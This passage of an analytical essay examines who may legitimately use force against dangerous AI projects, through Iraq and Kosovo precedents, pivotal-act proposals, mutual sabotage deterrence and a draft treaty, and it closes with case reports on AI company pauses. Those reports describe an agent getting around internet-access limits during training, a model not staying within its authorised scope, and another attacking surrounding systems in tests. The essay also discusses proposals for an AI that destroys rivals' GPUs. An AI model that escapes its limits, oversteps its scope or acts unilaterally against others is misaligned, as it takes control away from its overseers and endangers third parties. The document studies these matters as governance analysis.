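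An independent commission, set up on Sweden's initiative, concluded in 2000 that NATO's intervention in Kosovo was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it justified because diplomacy had been exhausted and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. These findings are consistent because legality and the right to act are separate questions. But most NATO governments never conceded that they had broken the law, so they did not seek the open ratification that Oren Gross proposed. The commission could give an opinion but had no power to penalise anyone.

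Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that Russia cited the arguments for Kosovo when it annexed Crimea and when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Locke had made a similar observation about the successors of wise princes. Russia's cases were far weaker, but no recognised body had ruled on what made Kosovo different.

### Iraq, 2003

The United States, Britain and their partners invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The US Congress had authorised the war in October 2002, and the British House of Commons voted for it two days before it began. The Security Council had given Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm in November 2002. The allies later drafted another resolution to clear the way for war, but withdrew it when they could not get it passed and claimed that older resolutions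 gave them enough authority.

By then the inspectors had been back in Iraq for more than three months. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, had found only a few empty chemical munitions, though Iraq had not accounted for large quantities of material it had once possessed. The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on 7 March there was no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were not authentic.

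Congress and Parliament had relied on much the same intelligence, so their two votes in favour were little better as evidence than one. Five judges who all read the same forged log would have the same problem. Inspectors with independent access to the evidence found that the Niger documents were forged within weeks of receiving them, which a larger majority in either legislature would not have revealed.

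Blix told the Council that he needed months to finish his work. The allies had that time, because no Iraqi attack was imminent. The pressure to act sooner came largely from their own decision to send an army to the Gulf, where they could not keep it indefinitely. Nobody was in a position to stop them. France and Russia could veto a resolution authorizing the invasion, but the allies could invade without one.

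After the invasion, an American-led team searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. In 2005 a US presidential commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong", but it had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence. A British inquiry reported in 2016 that the war had not been a last resort and that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair both won re-election after the search had found no stockpiles, Bush gave the director of the CIA a Medal of Freedom, and no court tried anyone for the decision to invade.

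Acting without broad support cost the invaders money. Buchanan and Keohane noted in 2004 that other countries had paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the UN Security Council had approved, while the United States had so far paid more than 80 per cent of the cost of the Iraq War that began in 2003. The Iraqis who died had no say in any of these judgements.

The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that the failure in Iraq had all but ruled out another preventive war, because neither Americans nor other countries would agree to one. But in June 2025 Israel bombed Iran, saying Iran was close to being able to build nuclear weapons, and the United States then struck three Iranian nuclear sites. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence. US intelligence officials had testified in March that Iran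 was not building a weapon, although shortly before the strikes the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Russia and China condemned the strikes, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the US strikes a dangerous escalation, and the G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, President Trump said the aim was to eliminate imminent threats. Guterres condemned the attacks and Iran's retaliation.

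### Buchanan and Keohane's proposal

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane published their scheme for preventive force in 2004, when the search for Iraq's weapons was failing. They rejected both a complete ban and a rule that let the threatened state decide. Banta (2018) summarises Buchanan's reasoning in *Grasping neither war nor peace*. If a state may strike to stop an unjust attack expected in the next moment, there is no obvious reason in principle why it may not strike to stop a later one. The longer interval calls for more caution because it leaves more room for error. The danger must also be extreme, such as a wrongful plan that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights.

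A state that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body investigate afterwards whether its claims had been accurate and its use of force proportionate. If not, the state would face penalties, such as paying compensation or losing much of its say in how to run the occupied country. The scheme could require a powerful state to put money in escrow beforehand so that it could not refuse to pay. The Council could also treat votes on the investigation as procedural, so that no permanent member could veto the findings.

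States that had opposed the attack would also be held accountable for what they had said. If the investigation found that the threat had been real, they might have to pay for reconstruction or provide peacekeepers. The scheme would therefore penalise missed threats as well as false alarms. Article 51 penalises neither, because the state that used force reports on itself and the Charter sets out no consequences if the report is unfavourable.

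If the Security Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own accountability procedures. This fallback would reduce the power of a single veto and put some pressure on the permanent members to justify their vetoes.

One criticism is that preventive force is unfair to its target. In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), Steven Lee asks how a country can be liable to attack for aggression it has not yet committed. Buchanan and Keohane compare the case to criminal conspiracy, where people can be punished for planning a crime. The comparison works best when there is proof of a plan. It would be hard to apply to a company that is careless with a dangerous model but has not planned to harm anyone.

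Banta reports several objections from other critics, who doubt that the procedure would produce accurate decisions. David Luban argues that any general rule allowing states to attack distant threats would permit too many wars. David Rodin points out that wars tend to escalate in ways that even careful planners fail to foresee. Richard Tuck suspects that the procedure could bind powerful states only if it amounted to a world sovereign. Buchanan replies that these critics assume states would keep behaving as they do now, when the prospect of penalties might change that. Neither side can test its view, because nobody has built the institutions.

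Banta himself concludes that if Iraq had been invaded under such a scheme, the scheme would not have done enough to reduce the harm that followed the fall of the government. A people who have attacked nobody are likely to resent an invasion, whatever procedure the invaders followed. This objection is stronger against wars that replace a government than against a strike on a single building.

Buchanan and Keohane later changed their minds about the coalition of democracies. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they worry that democratic leaders, who answer to their own voters, may undervalue harm to foreigners. Russia and China would also probably see the coalition as an alliance against them, and might stop cooperating on other problems. They propose instead that a democracy sign a contract allowing chosen states to intervene on its territory if, for example, a violent coup overthrows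 its government. The government could revoke the contract at any time, but people who had seized power by force could not.

For drone strikes, they proposed an even milder scheme in *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*. States would set out their decision procedures beforehand and publicly justify particular strikes afterwards, while an ombudsperson would investigate and publicise possible abuses. Because this scheme relies mainly on publicity, it would be easier to set up than the 2004 one but also easier for a determined government to ignore.

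### From reactors to data centres

Osirak, Kosovo and Iraq are famous partly because people still argue about them, so we can't use them to estimate how often preventive force goes wrong. Less famous cases support both restraint and force. In the early 1960s, US officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but held back. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the catastrophe some officials had feared did not follow. In 2007 Israel secretly destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor, and the Security Council never condemned the attack.

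Two elected legislatures approved the invasion of Iraq on evidence that proved wrong, so agreement within a country does not always prevent action on a false alarm. None of the three attacks had the UN Security Council's approval, and the attackers faced little penalty for going ahead without it. A body with the sole right to declare an AI system a threat would have the same difficulty restraining any state strong enough to act without its approval.

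Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, finds it useful to compare AI with nuclear technology because both can do great good and great harm, and because the IAEA offers a model for an international AI agency. But he describes AI development as so scattered and competitive that any rules would be hard to monitor, and warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful system to a particular country.

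Inspectors at Osirak could count the fuel and watch what happened to it, but a data centre looks much the same from the outside whether its chips are training a dangerous model or recommending films. Inspectors would need access to the software, and experts who had examined the same model might still disagree about what it would do. It would also be harder to check afterwards whether the threat had been real. In Iraq, investigators could search for physical stockpiles and conclude that there were none. Investigators who found no trace of a dangerous model might not be able to tell whether the developer had deleted it, moved it or never had it.

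Force may also achieve less against software. Iraq could not quickly replace the Osirak reactor, which had taken years to build, but a developer can copy a model in advance and run it elsewhere. If an attack led other developers to work in secret, as the raid on Osirak seems to have led Iraq to do, outsiders would know even less about the next model.

AI may be easier to deal with in one respect, because a government whose own companies had lost control of an AI system might welcome help, as the American officials in RAND's exercises did. Saddam, by contrast, did not want anyone to stop his weapons programme. A government that wanted help could sign a version of Buchanan and Keohane's contract that names in advance which states may help shut down systems on its territory, and under what conditions. But governments would have to sign before they needed it, and Chesterman observes that major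 changes to international institutions have usually required a crisis, such as the world wars that preceded the League of Nations and the United Nations.

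## Plans to stop other people's AI: by one developer, by a rival state or under a treaty

Several people who fear AI have written plans for stopping AI that others are building. One plan leaves the decision to a single developer, another to rival states and a third to the signatories of a treaty. All three are mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Carrying out any of them in time would mean using sabotage or force against a system that had not yet harmed anyone.

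### One developer stops everyone else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Until late 2021 the definition also covered harmful events, so an AI that wiped out humanity would have counted. The online post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that he discouraged people from stretching the term. For example, a delay of a few years is not a pivotal act unless somebody has a way to use those years to achieve lasting safety.

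The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force. One suggestion is to copy the brains of careful thinkers into computers and run the copies fast enough to solve the safety problem. But the disputed cases involve stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky predicted that two years after the leading developer could build an AI capable of destroying the world, five other developers could too. A careful developer that held back would therefore change little. Building only a weak, safe system would not help much either, because somebody else would build a stronger one. Yudkowsky concluded that one developer must use such an AI to stop the others while very few have one. That AI would have to be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, at least for this one task.

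His best-known example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models. He did not recommend this, and said he chose the example to be frank about how frightening a real pivotal act could be.

Under this plan the developer judges the threat, mostly on its own forecast of what other laboratories will do. It would be claiming a right to act similar to that of someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to put out a fire. Nobody could review the decision in time to change it, because an act is pivotal only if others can't easily reverse it.

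The developer must also judge whether its own AI is safe enough to use. One defender of pivotal acts would settle this by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, comparing the risk of acting now with the risk that somebody else builds a dangerous AI while the team waits. A team that put the first risk at 20 per cent and the second at 50 would go ahead. But nobody knows how to estimate either risk well, and the team would be judging its own work. If several laboratories made the same comparison, the first to act would tend to be the one that most underestimated the danger of its own system, as the unilateralist's curse implies.

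### Critch: the intention does harm before the act

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, an influential criticism published in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch addressed people who believed that the best or only way to make humanity safe was to help one aligned team forcibly shut down all other projects, even if it did so without violence. He thought they were judging the act in isolation. A company needs years to acquire the means to shut down its rivals, and other people react to its intention during that time.

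The company's first problem is recruitment, because it needs employees who accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which then become reluctant to help them. Rival laboratories that learn of the plan are likely to be frightened and so have a reason to hurry or work in secret, which makes the race more dangerous.

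Critch also expected the plan to damage the company from within. As the company grows, its employees know each other less well. Someone who questions the plan may look like a future traitor, so colleagues begin to distrust each other and managers lose the benefit of honest disagreement. If the company builds a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may act rashly when a mistake would do the most harm.

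Critch also argued against the inference that force is necessary because governments are not regulating AI. In his view, before a company can build an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and they can help bring about regulation. Critch accepted that humanity may need physical means of shutting down an AI that is out of control, but he did not want AI developers to plan and build them.

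*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, also from 2022, sets out his alternative. He argued that humanity may still need to change direction sharply, but that many people and institutions could each contribute part of the change. His main worry was with getting all of it from a single person, institution or AI system, "not with the 'pivot'" itself. He conceded that involving more parties makes coordination harder, but nobody then has to take such an extreme risk, and the change can happen piece by piece. As an example, he imagined a far more secure internet with a distributed network of devices that could physically disable equipment running rogue AI.

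Yudkowsky replied that this example sounded gentle only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor the world's computers, control the devices and deal with countries that refused to take part, and he suspected that this would need something close to a world dictatorship. His reply shows that dividing the work among many institutions does not remove the coercion. The division is still useful because a network whose controls several governments share is harder for one of them to misuse.

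The other main reply was that Critch's process would never happen. Governments have not effectively banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, although its risks are much easier to understand than those of AI. Yudkowsky challenged Critch to get that research banned first. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting governments to act together. He thought aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely. Critch answered that Wentworth was still ignoring how the intention to act alone affects everyone else.

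Wentworth was right to ask for the comparison, but his own estimate has little to support it. Critch's predictions about staff and rivals are also untested, because nobody has attempted a pivotal act and, as he observed, the successful AI laboratories did not seem to have adopted the idea. His predictions do at least fit what people already know about secretive organisations and arms races.

Another reader asked what the developer would do the next day. Every government would regard it as an enemy, and chip manufacturers would start rebuilding their factories. To make the result last, the company would have to defend itself against the world's armies and then govern, or persuade governments to cooperate. An AI that could do all this safely might be almost as hard to build as one that could safely do anything. This is a serious problem for the plan, whose appeal was that a developer would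 need to align its AI for only one task. Defenders suggested acts that might provoke less resistance, such as mass persuasion, but did not present them as realistic. Using an AI to persuade every government to obey would raise the same question of who gave its owners the right to rule.

### Mutual sabotage between states

A state that learned of a plan for a pivotal act would have strong reason to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

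A rival state has reason to stop another country's AI project whether or not it trusts the engineers to keep control of the AI. If the project succeeds and they keep control, its owner may become powerful enough to dominate everyone else, and if they lose control, the AI may threaten everyone, including its makers. The rival could begin with espionage and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally attack the data centres physically. A government that expects this response should conclude that a bid for dominance would fail and decide against it.

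Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state judges the threat for itself, largely on what its spies report. It claims a right of self-preservation, and its decision is reviewed only by other states, which may retaliate. MAIM is partly a prediction of what states will do anyway, and even if the prediction is correct, that doesn't make their conduct legitimate.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to destroy an attacker's cities, whereas MAIM mainly threatens to make a project fail. Suppose that success would be worth G to the state making the bid, that losing the project to sabotage would cost it L, and that rivals would stop the bid with probability s. The bid is a bad gamble only if:

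s × L > (1 − s) × G

If a state values dominance at nine times what it would lose through sabotage, the threat of sabotage will deter it only if rivals are more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. A leader who values dominance even more will accept worse odds.

False alarms weaken deterrence further. If rivals also sabotage a state that is *not* making a bid, with probability f, restraint has a cost of its own. The state then does better to hold back only if:

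(s − f) × L > (1 − s) × G

When G and L are equal, sabotage must work more than 50 per cent of the time if rivals never attack innocent projects, and more than 65 per cent of the time if they attack 30 per cent of innocent projects. The threshold rises because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has little reason to behave well. These figures are illustrative, but they show why MAIM needs accurate intelligence as well as effective weapons.

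It is unclear what states should watch for, because AI improves by degrees, whereas a missile launch is a distinct event. Hendrycks and his co-authors single out projects in which AI takes over AI research, so that each system helps to build a better one. Laboratories already use AI for part of this work, so rivals would have to decide how much automation is too much, and tell each other, before the threat could deter anyone. If they drew the line in different places, one government could cross the other's line without knowing.

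Jason Ross Arnold focuses on visibility in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and measure a data centre's power supply, but a better training method may leave no trace visible to satellites. Peter Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A defender of MAIM could answer that a bid for dominance would probably need an enormous amount of hardware and many employees, some of whom would talk. This is plausible for now, but less so if developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

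The threat of sabotage may also backfire, because a government that expects an attack can hide its computers, disperse them or try to finish sooner. A rival that sees its opportunity closing then has a reason to strike early, as Israel did at Osirak. If the target has nuclear weapons, an attack on a data centre could start a war far worse than the loss of the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and make their projects more transparent. But all of these precautions require some cooperation between states that are preparing to sabotage each other.

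*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the leading state could reassure its rivals. A promise alone not to seek dominance would do little, since a state that was seeking it would make the same promise. Rivals would need evidence both that the leader's AI is safe and that the leader is limiting its own power, because they fear a controlled superintelligence as well as an uncontrolled one.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty describes some early steps that the United States and China could take for this purpose. They would jointly commit not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would open secure channels between senior officials, disclose information about their most consequential systems and notify each other before major training runs. Later they would jointly test inspection methods. Notification alone is weak reassurance, because a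 state could announce some training runs and hide others. A cap on the leader's own training runs, with foreign inspectors on site, would be more convincing because the leader would give up some of its advantage. But inspectors might also learn where a data centre is most vulnerable, and a government that expects sabotage will be reluctant to reveal that.

### What the draft treaty allows

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky also proposed a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it, even in a country that had not agreed to it. In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would give states a more limited power of this kind.

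The treaty would begin with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. An Executive Council, initially just those two, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track AI chips and inspect data centres. The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Developers would need permission for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and could not normally exceed 10^24.

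The drafters want the ban to apply everywhere. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members would first try export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out. Article XII, "Protective Actions", applies if these fail.

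Any member state may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to develop superintelligence, or imminently intends to. The target need not be a member. Measures may include cyber operations, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The Council can recommend such action, but a member does not need its permission.

Under Article II, a developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to show only that the training run was too large, not that the resulting model would be dangerous. The limit is also low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. A country that repeated this training run without authorisation after the treaty took effect would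 be presumed to be building an AI that could destroy humanity.

The drafters set the limit so low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods will make future models more capable for the same amount of computation. A numerical limit is also much clearer than the red lines of MAIM. But the drafters chose it as a cautious rule for inspections, so exceeding it is not necessarily good enough evidence for an attack. The head of the technical body could also change the limit immediately in an urgent case. The change would last thirty days without the Council's approval, unless a Council member vetoed it, so one official could widen the range of projects that members may attack for a month.

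**When force is allowed.** Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and members should use them only as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But this order does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the acting state decides whether it faces one. Since Article XII describes threats from superintelligence as fast, a government in a hurry could easily use the exception.

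Members must minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They may not use an action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or seizing resources. These limits are useful because they would let other members condemn an attack that grew into an invasion like that of Iraq.

The acting state must issue a public statement when it acts, or as soon as security permits. In it, the state must explain its protective purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, set out the conditions for stopping, and commit to stop once the target meets them. The target then knows how to end the attack, and outsiders can tell if the attacker's aims expand. But the state does not have to publish its evidence, or even give it to the Council beforehand. A government relying on forgeries like the Niger documents could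 meet all four requirements and still be wrong about the facts.

An action must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant hardware, or the acting state decides that the threat has abated. There is no fixed time limit. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so if either were the attacker, it could apparently block a certificate that obliged it to stop.

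The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand extra monitoring, make the offending state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against that state. On paper, these penalties are heavier than those the attackers faced after Osirak, Kosovo or Iraq. But the Council's only members are the two great powers, which decide by consensus, and the draft doesn't bar a state from reviewing its own conduct. Each could therefore block a finding against itself, while smaller states in the treaty would answer to both.

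A second version of the draft handles this better. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Article XII is almost identical, but its Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions need a majority and no member has a veto, so the Council could condemn an American or Chinese attack over the attacker's objection. It must also report its review to a conference of all members. Great powers would be less likely to sign this version. The November draft's commentary gives two reasons for a small Council: the United States and China both have to be in the agreement, and fewer parties can change it more quickly.

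In both versions, the members agree on a rule beforehand, but each may decide for itself whether the rule justifies an attack, subject to review afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. They include Protective Actions explicitly because they believe deterrence depends on everyone knowing the consequences. In this respect, the treaty is a form of MAIM with a published red line, some limits on force and a body that can hear complaints. David Abecassis, one of the drafters, has described a "defensive military coalition" as a key way of thinking about the agreement.

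Prior agreement still matters among members, because each promises on signing not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. A member whose data centre was attacked would have accepted the rule in advance, much as a country would under Buchanan and Keohane's contracts for intervention. An accused member would also have a chance to clear itself. It must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the Council orders an inspection, the member must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The drafters hope this is quick enough that accusers will wait for the result.

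A country outside the treaty gets almost none of this procedure. Under international law, a treaty generally cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. The draft relies instead on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which many lawyers would not extend to a project that might become dangerous later. If the treaty conflicted with the Charter, the Charter would take priority under its Article 103. The members' promise not to call an attack aggression would not bind the country they attacked, its allies or the Security Council. A member could not escape Article XII by leaving the treaty either, because the If Anyone Builds It draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards.

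Scher and colleagues admit their proposal gives up some benefits of AI and creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think continuing the race would be much worse. They also concede that governments lack the political will to adopt the plan, and they repeat this in the July 2026 version.

### What inspectors would have to establish

To check that members were obeying the treaty, inspectors would first have to find the AI chips. Members would have to move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The treaty's drafters expect inspectors to find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers, and to track new ones from the few factories that make them.

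The treaty is much better at exposing large violations than small ones, because its cut-off of sixteen chips makes a large secret training run very slow. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second each, would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they could reach 10^22 in roughly fifteen days, so a developer with a small cluster could hide a run that it should have reported.

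Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips in monitored facilities were doing. Under the draft, a data centre could run existing models for its customers but could not train a large new one. The proposed methods include measuring power use and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work elsewhere to check the declaration. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, MIRI would have the facility shut down. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, which is easier to justify when the computers are idle than when a hospital depends on them.

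They would also have to check that nobody was discovering much better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only about 3.7 × 10^22, and much smaller clusters would become worth monitoring. The draft therefore restricts some research as well as hardware. By the draft's estimate, the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting much attention.

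Even perfect inspections would show only whether members were keeping to the limits, not whether a model below the limits was safe or one above them was dangerous. Inspectors might have no access at all to a country outside the treaty, so members would have the weakest evidence about the places where they were most likely to use force.

### A suspected training run outside the treaty

Suppose a wealthy country has stayed out of the treaty. Satellite images show a new data centre with enough power for 10,000 H100s. An engineer who has left the country tells an American intelligence agency that the centre began training a general-purpose model on Monday morning. The government insists that the centre is only running existing models for the country's hospitals. If the engineer is right and the chips work at half their top speed, the training run will pass 10^24 FLOP about 56 hours after it began,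 on Wednesday afternoon.

A developer planning a pivotal act would have little need for the engineer's report. It intends to stop every competing project, so it would disable this data centre whether the chips were training a new model or helping doctors. Its judgement is about AI development in general, and evidence that one data centre was innocent would not change it. The hospitals would lose their service along with everyone else, and no court or council could restore it. If the developer's own AI was not ready, it could respond to the report only by working faster.

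Under MAIM, the United States would ask whether the country was making a bid for dominance. A run that had just passed 10^24 FLOP probably would not qualify, since many companies have trained much larger models. MIRI estimates that about thirty models were above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. The United States might keep watching, which would avoid a false alarm if the engineer was mistaken, but would miss a threat if the country had found a method that made its model far more capable than its size suggested.

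If they decided that the country was bidding for dominance, they could sabotage the data centre without telling anyone. The country might blame a neighbour and retaliate against it. It might also conclude that it needed a better-hidden data centre. Nobody outside the American government would learn how good the evidence had been, and the agency would probably be the one to judge whether it had been right to believe the engineer.

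The treaty would give the United States a clearer case for acting. The presumption about superintelligence would apply once American officials had credible evidence that the run had crossed the limit or was about to. The Council could ask the country to explain itself or invite inspectors, but could not force it to do either. Sanctions would take far longer than 56 hours to work, so American officials could call the situation time-sensitive and go directly to a Protective Action. China could object within the Council but could not prevent the action.

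But Wednesday afternoon is only when the model would pass the legal limit. People have already trained models well above that limit without losing control of them, and passing it would not make this one dangerous. The Americans would need another reason to think a week's delay mattered, such as evidence of a new training method. Without such a reason, they could give the country a few days to admit neutral inspectors. A refusal would be a little more evidence against the country, though governments also refuse inspections to protect military secrets or out of pride.

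Suppose instead that they attack on Tuesday night and publish the required statement, but the engineer was lying. The attack may have destroyed the computers that could have shown reviewers what the data centre was doing. In a two-member Council, the United States would have to agree to any finding against itself. The attacked country could not bring a complaint under the treaty, since only members can, and the draft's penalties do not include compensation for the hospitals. In the fifteen-member version, eight votes would be enough to condemn the attack even if every Council member voted, and all the treaty's members would receive the report.

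Several changes would make the review more useful without slowing the response much. The acting state could have to deposit its evidence with the technical body before it attacked, which might take only minutes. It could lose its vote on its own case, and the target could have the right to give evidence and claim compensation. The treaty could also let one member briefly interrupt a suspected training run but require the Council's agreement before anyone destroyed the hardware, much as the judge may order a short pause but not extend it. That would protect the hospitals from a permanent mistake. However, if the engineer was telling the truth, it would also let either of two rival powers save a dangerous project by refusing to agree.

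## Case reports: companies, employees and private citizens acting on their own judgement

The secret data centre is invented, but AI companies have had to decide whether to stop real systems, usually their own. They made most of these decisions without consulting anyone outside the company. The best-known early case was about a chief executive rather than a model.

### The OpenAI board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a business. Its directors owed their duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, which the organisation's rules allowed.

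The four OpenAI board members who fired Sam Altman accused him in their announcement of not being "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They did not consult Microsoft, the largest investor, or prepare the staff. The following year one of the four, Helen Toner, gave reasons that employees had not known when they had to choose a side. She said the four had expected Altman to undermine them if he got any warning, and that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

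After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left.

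A law firm hired to review Altman's dismissal from OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him. The firm attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

The directors were not judging whether an AI was a threat. But a board that ordered its engineers to delete a dangerous model could face the same resistance, especially if it kept its reasons secret. The directors had formal authority, but they needed the cooperation of people who could leave for a competitor.

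### Withheld models and paused training

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. It gave the model to organisations it chose, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic didn't need permission to hold back its own product. But its choice of recipients affected others, since a bank left off the list couldn't look for its weak points as soon as a bank on it, and had nobody to appeal to.

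Two months earlier, Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will require of itself as its models improve. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company that pauses alone may fall behind careless ones. However, a pledge that a company can withdraw on its own gives outsiders little protection, and they are most likely to need that protection when competition is fierce.

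OpenAI's similar set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity skill. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level, and it slowed the model's development. A White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

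OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company's new safety monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it was checking.

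The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI classed Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, so OpenAI was accepting some false alarms.

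OpenAI published some of its evidence. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. In another test, the models could attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI set the threshold, designed these tests and decided that the results were good enough.

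Within weeks OpenAI stopped work again, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. The company ended that run and paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 1 September the company had named staying within scope as one of Astra's strengths, so good behaviour in one version of a model is weak evidence about the next.

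These pauses slowed OpenAI in a race with Anthropic, and they are evidence against the view that companies will never put safety first. But each time, the company also decided how long the pause would last and what would end it. Only people inside OpenAI can find out whether shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a response to a false alarm.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

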